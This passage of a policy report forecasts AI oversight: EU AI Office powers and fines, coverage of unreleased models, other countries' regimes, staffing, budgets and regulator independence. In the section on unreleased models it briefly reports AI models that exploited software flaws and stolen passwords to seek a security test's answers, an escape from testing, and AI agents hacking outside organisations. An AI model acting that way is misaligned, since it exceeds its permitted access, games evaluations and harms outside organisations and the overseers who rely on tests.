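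The Office has stronger powers over these systems than over the models inside them. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. National authorities must help, using the police if necessary. In some countries this requires permission from a judge, who may check that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive but may not question whether it is needed.

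The law also introduces daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily income or turnover, which continue until the company complies. For a company that earns €36.5 billion a year, or €100 million a day, the penalty could reach €5 million a day. After 219 days, the total would equal a one-off fine of 3 percent of annual turnover. Article 101 mentions periodic penalties when it explains how to set amounts, but it authorises only fines against model providers. The amending law also makes breaking a binding commitment a separate offence. Misleading answers about these systems fall under the 1 percent limit, while a company that uses a banned practice can be fined up to 7 percent of turnover.

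A lab that refuses to cooperate over its model might therefore face an investigation of its chatbot instead. But the right to enter premises applies only within the EU, and most of the largest labs do their research in the United States. Many of the duties that these powers would be used to enforce, those for high-risk systems, do not apply until December 2027 or later.

### Models that companies have not released

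The hardest legal question about the AI Office is whether its powers cover a model that is still in testing. The Hugging Face break-in made this question urgent. According to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing*, the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful one that OpenAI had not released. They found unknown software flaws and used them, along with stolen passwords, to look for the answers to a security test. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding, in its technical report, that an internal research model had "the broadest confirmed role in the incident".

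The argument against coverage begins with the Act's definitions. The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, as the text on SpringLex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations* shows. A provider is, roughly, someone who places a model on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, argues that together these definitions leave a structural gap, because the duties to test models and report incidents begin at release, while the dangerous behaviour occurred before it.

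The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that a provider's duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. Soares also reports that the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed a report the Act required on an earlier escape from testing in May. If the Act did require that report, the Commission must think the law covers at least some testing incidents. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) also reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, and Andrš warns companies not to assume that an internal model is out of scope. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus, because the Act is a product law built around the moment of sale.

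Both readings could be partly right. If a company eventually sells a model, it seems reasonable to hold the company responsible for how it trained and tested that model. A research model that never leaves the lab is a harder case. The power to keep a model off the market does not solve this problem, because the Commission needs initial evidence of a breach to use it, and an unreleased model can be in breach only if the Act's duties already apply to it. Procedural rules cannot extend the scope of the Act they implement.

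Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. A court may eventually have to decide whether the Act covers such incidents. Until one does, a forecast about a fine for a testing incident should include the risk that the Commission's reading of the Act fails on appeal, as well as the usual doubts about evidence and willingness to enforce. That reading probably has a better than even chance of surviving if the model later went on sale, and a worse than even chance if the company only ever used it internally.

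### Powers outside the EU

No other jurisdiction in the table below has given a regulator all five powers over advanced AI together with fines large enough to matter to a leading lab.

| Body or jurisdiction | Legal basis | Power to compel | Maximum penalty | Powers or duties in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Part of a government department, with no statute of its own | None | None | None yet |
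| US centre (CAISSI, formerly CAISI) | Part of the Commerce Department, with no statute of its own | None | None | None yet |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | The science ministry can demand documents, inspect companies and order corrections | 30 million won (about $20,000) | January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year for fines |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act | The government can investigate and give guidance, and companies are expected to cooperate | None | September 2025 |
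| California | SB 53 | Developers have to publish safety protocols and report critical incidents | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York | RAISE Act | Developers have similar duties to publish and report | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |

South Korea's ministry has a wide range of powers, but its maximum fine is less than many engineers earn in a month or two. California's maximum penalty is larger, but its powers are narrower. eTrade for all describes the state's SB 53 as the first enforceable American system aimed at the most powerful models. The law protects employees who raise safety concerns and lets the attorney general sue developers that break it, but no California agency can demand access to a model or order changes to it. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the state's maximum penalty for one violation is 0.005 percent of revenue,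 compared with 3 percent in the EU.

Japan's law deliberately relies on cooperation. It gives the government a formal role in investigating harm, and companies that value good relations with ministries may well follow the government's guidance. But a company that declines to follow it faces no penalty, so Japan's enforcement capacity is closer to Britain's than to South Korea's.

### How to forecast a promise of powers

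Governments often set up a body first and promise to give it powers later. Such promises can take years to keep, and some governments abandon them, as two British cases show.

The Digital Markets Unit started work in April 2021 inside the Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's competition regulator. Ministers wanted it to police the largest technology companies, but it had no new powers to do so. Parliament passed the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act in May 2024, and the powers took effect in January 2025, three years and nine months after the unit started work. The unit spent that time hiring staff and studying the companies, and the authority opened its first investigation under the new law within weeks of the powers taking effect.

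The Audit, Reporting and Governance Authority (ARGA) was meant to replace the Financial Reporting Council, which oversees auditors, but it never opened. After the construction company Carillion collapsed in 2018, John Kingman led an independent review of the council, and that December he recommended replacing it with a stronger regulator. Successive governments supported the idea, and the King's Speech of July 2024, which lists planned legislation, included a draft bill. Ministers dropped the plan in early 2026. The council kept supervising auditors throughout, so the government could put off the law each year without an obvious breakdown in oversight.

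A forecaster can turn cases like these into a rough starting rate. Let h be the chance that a legislature passes the promised law in a given year, and c the chance that the government abandons the promise. If both stay constant, the chance of a law within n years is

P = h / (h + c) × [1 − (1 − h − c)ⁿ]

The Digital Markets Unit waited about three years for the law that gave it powers, and ministers abandoned ARGA after about seven. That makes one law and one abandonment in ten years of waiting, so h and c are each about 0.1. The formula then gives a 24 percent chance of a law within three years, 34 percent within five and 50 percent eventually. Two well-known cases from one country cannot support precise estimates. They do show that the time limit matters, because the Digital Markets Unit's law would have narrowly missed a three-year deadline even though the government kept its promise.

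Several things should move a forecast away from this starting rate. A bill before parliament is much better evidence than a consultation, because ministers have drafted the clauses and found time to debate them. A promise is weaker evidence if an existing body can manage without the law, as happened with ARGA. A forecast also has to allow for the gap between passing a law and using it, which was seven months for the Digital Markets Unit.

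Britain has a bill through which it can enact its plans for AI, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In October 2026 the government tabled the amendment on inspections and tests, but its language that month was more tentative than the amendment. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) promised to "explore strengthening" parts of the bill and to look at how companies could report near misses, with the details still to be worked out with parliamentarians and technical experts. Because the bill exists, there is perhaps a 55 percent chance that ministers or a regulator will have some power to compel AI testing by the end of 2028. The chance that the AI Security Institute will hold that power is perhaps 10 percent, since the amendment would give it to the government.

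The American centre has a different problem. A House bill would write it into law, making it harder for a future administration to close. But the bill would not by itself make the centre a regulator, and a lab could still refuse to give it a model. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It would authorise $20 million a year for six years and rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, withdrew amendments to raise that sum and to lift a cap on the number of technical experts, leaving both questions for later.

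The unanimous committee vote is encouraging, though it partly reflects how little the bill requires of companies. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced. Obernolte is also drafting a broader bill with the Democrat Lori Trahan that would give the centre legal status and limit many state AI laws. Depending on its wording, the broader bill could strengthen the federal centre's position while weakening the Californian and New York laws, which do carry penalties.

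Compulsory testing would require a larger step. The newsletter AI Central reports that the White House considered such a step in spring 2026, when its economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared the idea to the approval of new drugs. The centre probably has an even chance of gaining a statutory basis by the end of 2028, and about a 15 percent chance of gaining the power to compel a company to submit a model by then. A question about whether Congress will "authorise the centre" would cover only the statutory basis.

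### The case for voluntary access

Some bodies may do better without legal powers. A company that trusts its testers can show them an unfinished model, explain how it works and let engineers talk freely, while one facing a legal demand has reason to route every answer through its lawyers and provide only what the law requires. Voluntary agreements can also cover models that a statute may not reach, so a lab can share an unreleased model without anyone having to decide whether it is "on the market".

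The testing institutes' record gives this argument some support. AI Central reports that the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in addition to renegotiated ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Cabinet Office confirmed in October that British scientists were testing the latest generation of models, following work with the developers and the US government. By contrast, the AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some leading models, including Anthropic's Mythos, in the months before the office's powers took effect, according to The Next Web.

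That comparison is weaker evidence about compulsion than it seems, because the AI Office could not yet compel anyone either. All three bodies relied on voluntary access, and the Americans and British were better placed to get it. The EU's cybersecurity agency had a similar experience to the AI Office's, spending weeks asking to join Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to Mythos, according to CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank. Voluntary access seems to depend heavily on which government is asking, and even a favoured tester can lose it, as the UK institute did when it went 17 days without new models in September 2026.

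The number of evaluations is also a poor measure of what a tester can achieve. It leaves out how deep the access was, whether a company delayed a release because of the findings, and which models the company withheld. Voluntary testing may be hardest to get when it would be most useful, because a lab has the strongest reason to refuse when it expects an embarrassing result.

Legal powers can work alongside cooperation. WSGR Data Advisor notes that the AI Office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if these fail. Hungary has gone further and proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading labs, according to Martino Lena. A company is likely to share more in such arrangements if it knows the office could otherwise demand the same material by law. If that is right, the AI Office should get earlier and deeper access to new models in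 2027 than it did before August 2026, without issuing many formal demands. If access does not improve, either companies doubt that the office will use its powers or the powers do not cover the models that matter.

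## Budgets and staff

To use its five powers, the AI Office needs engineers who can test models, lawyers who can write decisions that survive an appeal, and money to pay them. Research on financial regulators suggests that staff and budgets are a better guide to enforcement than the powers listed in a statute, although much of the evidence is indirect.

### Resources compared with powers on paper

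The research concerns securities regulators, whose work includes making companies publish honest accounts and catching insider traders. Economists cannot directly observe how well dozens of countries enforce securities law, so they measure the size of each country's stock market relative to its economy instead. If investors trust the regulator to protect them, more of them should buy shares, and the market should be larger.

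In 2006, La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer scored regulators on their formal powers and independence. A regulator gained points if it could investigate, order remedies or have offenders criminally punished. The size of stock markets had little connection with these scores, but it was connected with rules that helped investors protect themselves, such as disclosure requirements. The World Bank concluded from this that public enforcement mattered less than private enforcement.

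Jackson and Roe (2009), in *Public and private enforcement of securities laws*, objected that many regulators never use the powers they have. They replaced the scores with two measures of resources: the regulator's staff per million inhabitants and its budget per billion dollars of GDP. Their main sample had staff figures for 38 countries and budgets for 34, but gaps in other data left between 21 and 33 countries in each test. The four outcomes they studied were the total value of listed shares, trading volume, the number of listed companies and the amount raised by new listings. When they included both resources and formal powers in the same regression, resources were statistically significant in seven of eight tests and formal powers in one.

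Jackson and Roe controlled for national wealth, the efficiency of the courts, shareholders' rights and private enforcement. They estimated that each additional employee per million inhabitants went with a stock market larger by 6.8 percent of GDP, and each additional $1,000 of budget per billion dollars of GDP went with one larger by 0.73 percent of GDP. A country whose budget was one standard deviation higher, or about $109,000 per billion dollars of GDP, would therefore have a market larger by about 80 percent of GDP, which would double the average market in the sample.

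The two approaches rank the French and Dutch regulators differently. France's regulator scored 0.77 out of 1 for formal powers, well above the average of 0.52, but its budget relative to GDP was less than a third of the average. The Dutch regulator had slightly below-average powers and an above-average budget. If Jackson and Roe are right that resources matter more than formal powers, a forecaster who read only the statutes would have ranked the two in the wrong order.

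The coefficients are too large to take literally. Canada had about 39 securities regulators per million inhabitants and Spain had 8.5. If staffing caused the whole difference, Spain could add more than 200 percent of GDP to its stock market by matching Canada's staffing level. A few outliers also strongly influence the results in such a small sample. Hong Kong has both a huge market and a very well-funded regulator. Nigeria reported a budget four times that of the United States relative to GDP, and Jackson and Roe wondered whether someone had misplaced a decimal point. When they used a method that gives outliers less weight, the number of tests in which staffing was significant fell from 19 of 20 to eight, and the number for budgets fell from all 20 to 11.

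Budgets and staff numbers also don't measure a regulator's willingness to enforce. Britain and the United States spent almost the same on securities regulation relative to GDP, but American regulators imposed more formal sanctions, while British regulators concentrated on other kinds of supervision.

### Whether money causes better enforcement

Large stock markets could lead to bigger regulatory budgets, rather than the reverse. A country with a large stock market has many shareholders, who want the government to protect their savings and will support a bigger regulator. Jackson and Roe thought causation probably ran both ways, but they could not separate the two effects because their data covered each country at only one point in time.

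Following one regulator over time avoids some of this difficulty. In *Public enforcement of securities market rules*, Lohse, Pascalau and Thomann (2014) studied the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from shortly after the Second World War until 2010. When its budget rose, it opened more investigations but brought fewer enforcement cases, which they interpret as a sign that companies were complying better.

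Reduced effort by the SEC would not explain the drop in cases, because the SEC also opened more investigations. More investigations should uncover a larger share of breaches, so if the number of cases still falls, either companies are breaking the rules less often or more investigations are ending without a case. The first explanation is more plausible, though the second could account for part of the drop. The timing of budget increases also weakens the evidence. If Congress tends to give the SEC more money after a scandal, misconduct might have declined from its peak without the increase.

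*Capital-Market Effects of Securities Regulation* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2016) came closer to an experiment by comparing EU countries that had adopted new rules on market abuse and transparency with others that had not yet done so. All had to adopt the same directives, but they did so at different times, often because of their own legislative procedures. Shares became easier to trade once the rules were in place. The improvement was greater in countries that implemented them strictly and already had a tradition of strict regulation, so the common rules widened the gap between strong and weak regulators.

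This is good evidence that the same law can have different effects depending on who enforces it, and the AI Act also gives one text to 27 governments. It is weaker evidence about the effect of budgets, because how strictly a regulator implements a law depends on its habits and political support as well as its budget.

In *Public Enforcement of Securities Laws Is Effective*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Howell Jackson and Jeffery Zhang conclude that newer research has settled that causation runs from enforcement to markets. Jackson was defending an argument from the 2009 paper, and "settled" may be too strong. But the studies have different weaknesses and point the same way, so it is reasonable to believe that money improves enforcement, though nobody can say precisely by how much.

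All of these regulators had some law to enforce, so the research supports giving a budget more weight than a long list of powers only when a body has at least basic powers. It offers no evidence on how funding affects a body with no legal powers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

### How many people work at the AI Office

Published counts of the AI Office's staff range from about 35 to 145, mostly because they cover different groups of people. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) gives the most detailed breakdown, which came from a Commission official. In July 2026 the Office had 145 staff in six teams, with 38 people in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. The safety team studies and evaluates the most capable models. According to Soulier Avocats' *European Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership*,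 the compliance team handles investigations and sanctions and coordinates with member states. These two teams are the closest to enforcement, and their 72 people make up about half of the staff. Much of the rest of the Office promotes research and the use of AI in Europe.

The smaller totals usually refer to one of these teams. The Next Web reported in July that 36 people worked in the unit that evaluates advanced models, which is close to Soares's figure for the safety team. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement, which could describe either team. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told a member of the European Parliament earlier in the year that the safety unit had more than 40 people, mostly with technical backgrounds.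 *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times article from late September that put the unit's staff at about 40. These differences are small enough to come from rounding, a few departures or different ways of counting temporary staff.

| Date | Source | Group counted | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Transformer | Whole office | More than 125 |
| First half of 2026 | Pisonero Hernández | Whole office | More than 140 |
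| First half of 2026 | Pisonero Hernández | Safety unit | More than 40 |
| July 2026 | Soares | Whole office | 145 |
| July 2026 | Soares | Safety team | 38 |
| July 2026 | Soares | Regulation and compliance team | 34 |
| July 2026 | The Next Web | Unit that evaluates models | 36 |
| September 2026 | Uuk | Safety unit | About 40 |

The Commission has also proposed 38 more enforcement posts. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported on 31 July that the EU was already adding these people, but Soares had reported a day earlier that the posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Soares's account is more specific and probably correct, so these posts should not count as staff until the budget passes and the Office fills them. In November 2025, *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the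 Office wanted 53 more people to take over enforcement from national authorities and run a regulatory sandbox, a scheme for testing AI products under supervision. The two plans may overlap, so adding the figures together could count some posts twice.

The Office has been slow to meet its own staffing targets. When the Commission set it up in May 2024, it announced a staff of more than 140, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). The Office took about two years to reach that size. In autumn 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160. In July 2026 it had 145, so it had grown by at most 20 people in about ten months, after planning to hire 35 in three or four. Some recruits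 may have replaced people who left, but enforcement capacity depends on the net change.

AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short Czech article, says that eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission to increase enforcement staff to 160 by 2030. It gives the current staff as 36, which leaves out the compliance team. From 36, the Office would have to add 124 people in about four and a half years, or about 28 a year, which is faster than the entire Office has grown recently. With the compliance team included, the current staff is 72, and the Office would need 88 more people, or about 20 a year. That is possible if nearly all of the Office's growth goes to these two teams. Transformer reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had asked for even more, with at least 200 people in the safety and compliance units alone.

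Nobody has published a convincing calculation of how many people the Office needs, so targets such as 160 and 200 are best treated as informed opinions. There is less dispute that it needs more staff. The Next Web reported that five members of the European Parliament from different political groups told the Commission in May 2026 that the Office's resources did not seem to match its tasks. The amending law has since added to those tasks.

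### British and American budgets

The UK's AI Security Institute has far more money than its American counterpart, CAISI. ABC News puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. That implies a British budget of about $80 million.

British announcements are consistent with that. The government's 2025 spending review pledged £240 million for the institute, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Highways Magazine reported that the review's wider AI funding covers the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30. If the £240 million covers the same years, the institute will receive an average of £60 million a year, or roughly $80 million at the exchange rate of about $1.34 to the pound used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

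In October 2026, the government added £120 million for the institute's testing and research (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). How much this widens the gap depends on how many years the money covers. Spread over the three financial years from 2027–28, it would raise the annual budget to £100 million, or about $134 million, more than 13 times CAISSI's allocation. If the institute spent it all in one year, mostly on computers, its budget would rise sharply for that year, but it would have little extra money for salaries afterwards.

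The House bill would authorise $20 million a year, which is double CAISI's present allocation but only about 15 percent of $134 million. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money. A lab may prefer a competent tester to an incompetent one, particularly when the tester cannot fine it.

The EU has given its AI Office stronger powers than Britain gave its institute, but less money. The British institute received initial funding of £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the AI Office, according to Transformer, which cites the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. In August 2025 the institute employed about 250 people, about 90 of them technical staff. The institute now says on its website that it has recruited more than 100 technical staff.

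If Parliament ever gave the British institute legal powers, the institute could start using them quickly because it already has the staff. CAISI, the American centre, would first have to hire most of its inspectors. A forecast that a body will gain powers by a certain date should therefore allow for a delay before it uses them, which will differ widely between bodies. Two years might be enough for a body like the British institute but optimistic for CAISI at its present size.

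### Why funded posts remain empty

A body with the budget for new posts still has to fill them. Pay is the AI Office's first difficulty. Transformer found that the office advertised salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000, with low taxes. Those salaries would be good in most professions, but technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year. EU pay scales leave managers little room to offer more. The British institute, by contrast, can pay above normal civil service rates.

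Recruitment also takes several months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Staff must be EU citizens, and there is informal pressure to balance nationalities. The British institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. It has opened an office in San Francisco, partly to recruit, according to AISI's *Announcing our San Francisco office*.

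Specialists also move between the oversight bodies. At least two AI Office staff joined the British institute in 2025, although Friederike Grosse-Holz had gone the other way and joined the AI Office's safety unit. Simon Möller joined the unit from Google, so low pay has not deterred every good candidate. But in autumn 2025 the Office had yet to hire a head of the safety unit or a lead scientific adviser, about nine months after applications for the adviser's post closed. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, had called talent the main bottleneck in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent not familiar faces*, and noted that the British and American institutes had made experience at leading AI companies one of their hiring targets.

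A simple calculation shows how much slow hiring and departures cost. If people stay in a post for T years on average and it takes V years to replace them, the post is occupied for a share of the time equal to

share filled = T / (T + V)

If staff stay for three years and replacing them takes nine months, each post is filled 80 percent of the time (3 / 3.75). If AI companies hire staff away after 18 months, that falls to 67 percent (1.5 / 2.25). Cutting the hiring time to three months would raise it to 86 percent, even with the shorter stays and no additional posts.

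New posts take even longer to produce results. Suppose the EU funds the 38 posts from January 2027, each takes nine months to fill, and new staff work at half speed for their first three months. The posts would then provide about five person-years of useful work in 2027 (38 × 0.25 × 0.5). Companies deciding how much risk to take that year would therefore face an office hardly stronger than it is now.

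The Office would have to add 28 people to its safety and compliance teams for them to reach 100 by the end of 2027. If the 38 posts are approved and all go to these teams, it would have to fill about three-quarters of them and replace anyone who leaves. Given its recent record, a probability of about 35 percent that it reaches 100 seems reasonable. The budget is weaker evidence than the number of technical and legal staff in post, how long vacancies last and whether the Commission has changed its pay or nationality rules.

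### Staff per company

By September 2025, 27 companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which gives them a way to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that did not sign, such as Meta, are also under supervision, so 27 is a usable minimum. The 72 people in the safety and compliance teams amount to 2.7 per signatory, and the 38 extra posts would raise that to 4.1.

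The AI Office has less than a third as many staff per company as the European Central Bank has for each bank it supervises directly. The central bank has more than a thousand supervisory staff of its own for a little over 110 of the euro area's largest banks, or about nine per bank, and national supervisors contribute many more. However, the work differs, because a bank has thousands of loans and counterparties to check every year, while an AI company may have only a few important models, though each can require months of specialised testing.

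Staff per company is the fairer measure here, rather than staff per inhabitant, which Jackson and Roe used, because a securities regulator may have to watch thousands of companies and brokers. The Office would look even weaker by their measure. It has 145 people, or about 0.3 per million EU inhabitants, compared with 0.43 at India's securities regulator, the lowest in their sample.

The average also doesn't show how the Office would divide its staff among companies. Touzet argues that it should concentrate on the few companies that develop the most capable models. If all 72 people worked on five companies, each company would have about 14, a higher ratio than the central bank's. The other companies would then be unlikely to face routine checks.

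Estimating the Office's caseload leads to a similar conclusion. Suppose a contested case needs eight people for two years, and half of the 72 staff can work on cases while the others answer questions, write guidance and coordinate with national authorities. The Office could then run four cases at once and finish about two a year. At that rate it could penalise several large companies within a few years, which would give it a chance of reaching stage 6, but it could not find most of the breaches at 27 or more companies.

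Jackson and Roe acknowledge that a small regulator can deter misconduct by choosing its cases well and imposing severe penalties. A small staff should therefore lower a forecaster's estimate of the Office's ability to detect breaches more than the estimated probability that it will ever impose a large fine. A small staff also makes the Office vulnerable to a company that contests everything, since one difficult case could occupy a quarter of its investigators.

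### Using other people's experts

An oversight body can draw on people it does not employ. The AI Act lets the Office appoint outside evaluators and provides for a scientific panel of independent experts. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes the panel's chair and vice-chair discussing cooperation with other advisory bodies in November 2026. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports the Commission department the Office belongs to, and the separate team that enforces the Digital Services Act has experience investigating technology companies. McNeil reports that the Commission has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which may reveal breaches that inspectors would miss.

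Payroll may understate the Office's capacity because the Office can also use outside experts. A specialist in biological weapons may be essential for one evaluation and have nothing to do for the rest of the year, so it makes sense to hire them by the day. Hiring outside experts can also avoid the pay scales and nationality rules that slow the Office's recruitment.

Jackson and Roe's results support part of the argument. Rules that require companies to disclose information predicted the size of stock markets about as well as public resources did. Outsiders such as analysts and journalists can read these disclosures at no cost to the regulator. But Jackson and Roe point out that disclosure rules depend in practice on a public authority that punishes false or missing disclosures. Rules that make it easier to sue companies, which also rely on outsiders, were not consistently associated with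 larger markets.

The most demanding duties in AI depend heavily on what companies report about themselves. An open letter by the Swiss organisation Pour Demain and others, which Uuk summarises, asks the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims, including those about how much computing power they used and how their models performed in tests. An outside auditor could do some of this work, but the Office would still need people who can tell whether the auditor asked the right questions, especially if the company paid for the audit.

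Outside evaluators also need the same access to models as the Office's own staff. When companies could refuse access, hiring a better evaluator would not have helped. Now that the Office can demand it, outside evaluators should become more useful, but Commission employees still have to write the demand, set the deadline and decide what to do if the company ignores it.

Oversight bodies also have difficulty staying independent of AI companies. Few people can test the most advanced models, and many of them have worked for the companies that build them, or hope to. Relying on those companies for equipment can also compromise independence. HM Treasury announced that a new British laboratory for AI and biosecurity will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The laboratory is not a regulator, so the arrangement may be worthwhile, but a regulator that relied on such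 credits would have to investigate companies that could withdraw them.

Outside help can therefore multiply the work of a competent core staff but cannot replace it. If each technical official can manage two outside specialists, 30 officials can direct 60 specialists, but three can direct only six. The officials also have to choose which cases to bring and defend them in court, where a company's lawyers will question how the evaluation was done. Contracts with evaluators and an active scientific panel should raise the forecast for a body like the AI Office, which has a few dozen specialists, but should hardly change it for a national authority with one or two.

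## Leadership turnover and political control

The head of an oversight body usually decides whether to bring a case that its investigators have prepared. A head whom a minister can dismiss for causing trouble, or who expects to leave within months, has little reason to start a dispute that may last for years. The risk that a head will avoid such disputes depends on both the body's formal independence, which is the protection from political interference that its founding law provides, and its actual independence, which is how far it makes decisions without that interference in practice.

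### Independence in law

*The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) describes Fabrizio Gilardi's widely used index of regulators' formal independence. The index covers the terms on which a regulator's head and board serve, politicians' ability to overturn its decisions, control over its money and staff, and the powers the law gives it. Each provision receives a score from 0 to 1. For example, a law scores 1 if it forbids reappointing the head, 0.5 if it allows one reappointment, and 0 if it allows more than one, because a head who wants another term has a reason to please the government. Gilardi averaged the scores within groups of related provisions and then averaged the group scores. The median regulator scored above 0.6 in Ireland and Italy but below 0.3 in Germany and Austria.

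Hanretty and Koop, in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, objected that nobody had tested whether these provisions deserved the weights that researchers gave them. They asked 175 regulators around the world what their laws contained and used the answers to test each provision. A provision is a poor measure of formal independence if it is no more common in laws that are otherwise protective, just as an exam question is a poor measure of knowledge if strong pupils do no better on it than weak ones.

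Four provisions failed this check: who appoints the head, who appoints the board, what the regulator must report to parliament, and whether it has sole responsibility for its field. The result on appointments is surprising because every index Hanretty and Koop knew of included appointment rules. These rules may have failed because a parliament can fill a board with partisans as easily as a minister can. The length of board members' terms was the most informative fact about a law.

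Provisions on money also received little weight. In the version of the index used for a later study, the source of a regulator's funding had a weight of 0.13 and control of its budget 0.16, compared with 1.52 for whether the head may hold another public office. These weights measure how closely a provision goes with the rest of the law, so a provision with a low weight can still matter. A government can give a regulator's head a secure six-year term but give the regulator too little money to work, so a forecaster has to check the budget separately.

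### Independence in practice

Actual independence is harder to measure than legal independence, because politicians seldom put their threats in writing. In a 1992 study of central banks in 72 countries, Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found that greater legal independence went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. Developing countries that replaced their central bank governors more often tended to have higher inflation. Some governments may have dismissed governors because inflation was already high, so the study does not prove that turnover caused it. But the results suggest that where governments often ignore the law, leadership turnover is a better guide to actual independence than the statute.

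The turnover rate used in that study is

turnover rate = 1 / average tenure of the body's heads, in years

If heads stay for five years on average, the rate is 0.2. Cukierman and Webb later added a second measure, political vulnerability:

political vulnerability = changes of government followed within six months by a change of head / all changes of government

A regulator's political vulnerability is the share of changes of government that are soon followed by the appointment of a new head, so a regulator that gets a new head soon after two of eight changes scores 0.25. This is a more specific measure of political control than the turnover rate, which also rises when heads retire or find better jobs.

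In *Shall the law set them free?*, Hanretty and Koop (2012) used turnover and political vulnerability to test whether formal independence leads to actual independence. They traced the careers of 321 chief executives at 87 regulators in 17 Western European countries, in fields including telecoms, energy, finance and competition. The average turnover rate was 0.19, or a tenure of a little over five years, and the highest was 0.73, or about 16 months. Average political vulnerability was 0.09.

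They combined the measures as follows:

actual independence = 1 − (z₁ + z₂) / 2

Here z₁ and z₂ are how many standard deviations a regulator's turnover rate and political vulnerability are above average. A regulator gets a score of 1 if both are average, and 0 if both are one standard deviation above average, which means a turnover rate of 0.31 and a political vulnerability of 0.23.

Hanretty and Koop then estimated how this score varied with formal independence, the rule of law and the number of veto players, meaning parties or institutions whose agreement a government needs to act. They controlled for the country's population and wealth, the political importance of the field, and how closely firms in the economy coordinate.

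| Factor | Coefficient | Effect of a one-standard-deviation increase |
|---|---|---|
| Formal independence | 1.12 | 0.25 |
| Rule of law | 1.40 | 0.56 |
| Veto players | 0.17 | 0.24 |

All three effects were statistically significant. The rule of law had by far the largest effect. One standard deviation on that measure is about the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom. Formal independence helped only modestly. Making Greece's financial regulator as independent as Germany's would require an increase of almost 2.25 points. To achieve that, Greece would have to become as law-abiding as Norway and give the regulator one of the strongest statutes in the sample.

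### Why the studies disagree

Martino Maggetti's study of 16 European regulators was less encouraging. He measured actual independence partly by politicians' influence over each regulator's budget and organisation, their contacts with it, and how often people moved between politics and the regulator. Gilardi and Maggetti report that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. Germany's financial regulator and Sweden's competition authority were more independent in practice than on paper, while the Dutch telecoms regulator and Sweden's financial regulator were less so. The regulators most independent of politicians tended to be older or to work in countries with several veto players.

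The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a factor can raise the odds of an outcome without being necessary or sufficient for it. Maggetti's data also covered only 16 regulators, and the estimated slope of 0.37, with a standard error of 0.43, is compatible with anything from a moderate negative effect to a large positive one.

Hanretty and Koop's result is also more fragile than it looks in the table. The correlation between formal and actual independence in their data was only 0.03. A positive effect appeared once they controlled for differences between countries. When they counted changes of head within nine or 12 months of a change of government, rather than six, the effect narrowly missed significance even at a lenient threshold. One explanation for the weak correlation is that, as Gilardi found, countries with few veto players tend to write more protection into their laws, perhaps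 because politicians there find it easier to interfere. If so, the regulators with the strongest legal protection would often be the ones most exposed to political pressure.

A strong statute is therefore better evidence for comparing regulators within one country than across countries. Statutory strength could help distinguish between the national authorities that enforce the EU AI Act, some of which are long-established regulators with their own founding laws. It is much less useful for comparing the AI Office, Britain's AI Security Institute and the American centre, because each sits inside a larger government body.

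### Independence and the quality of enforcement

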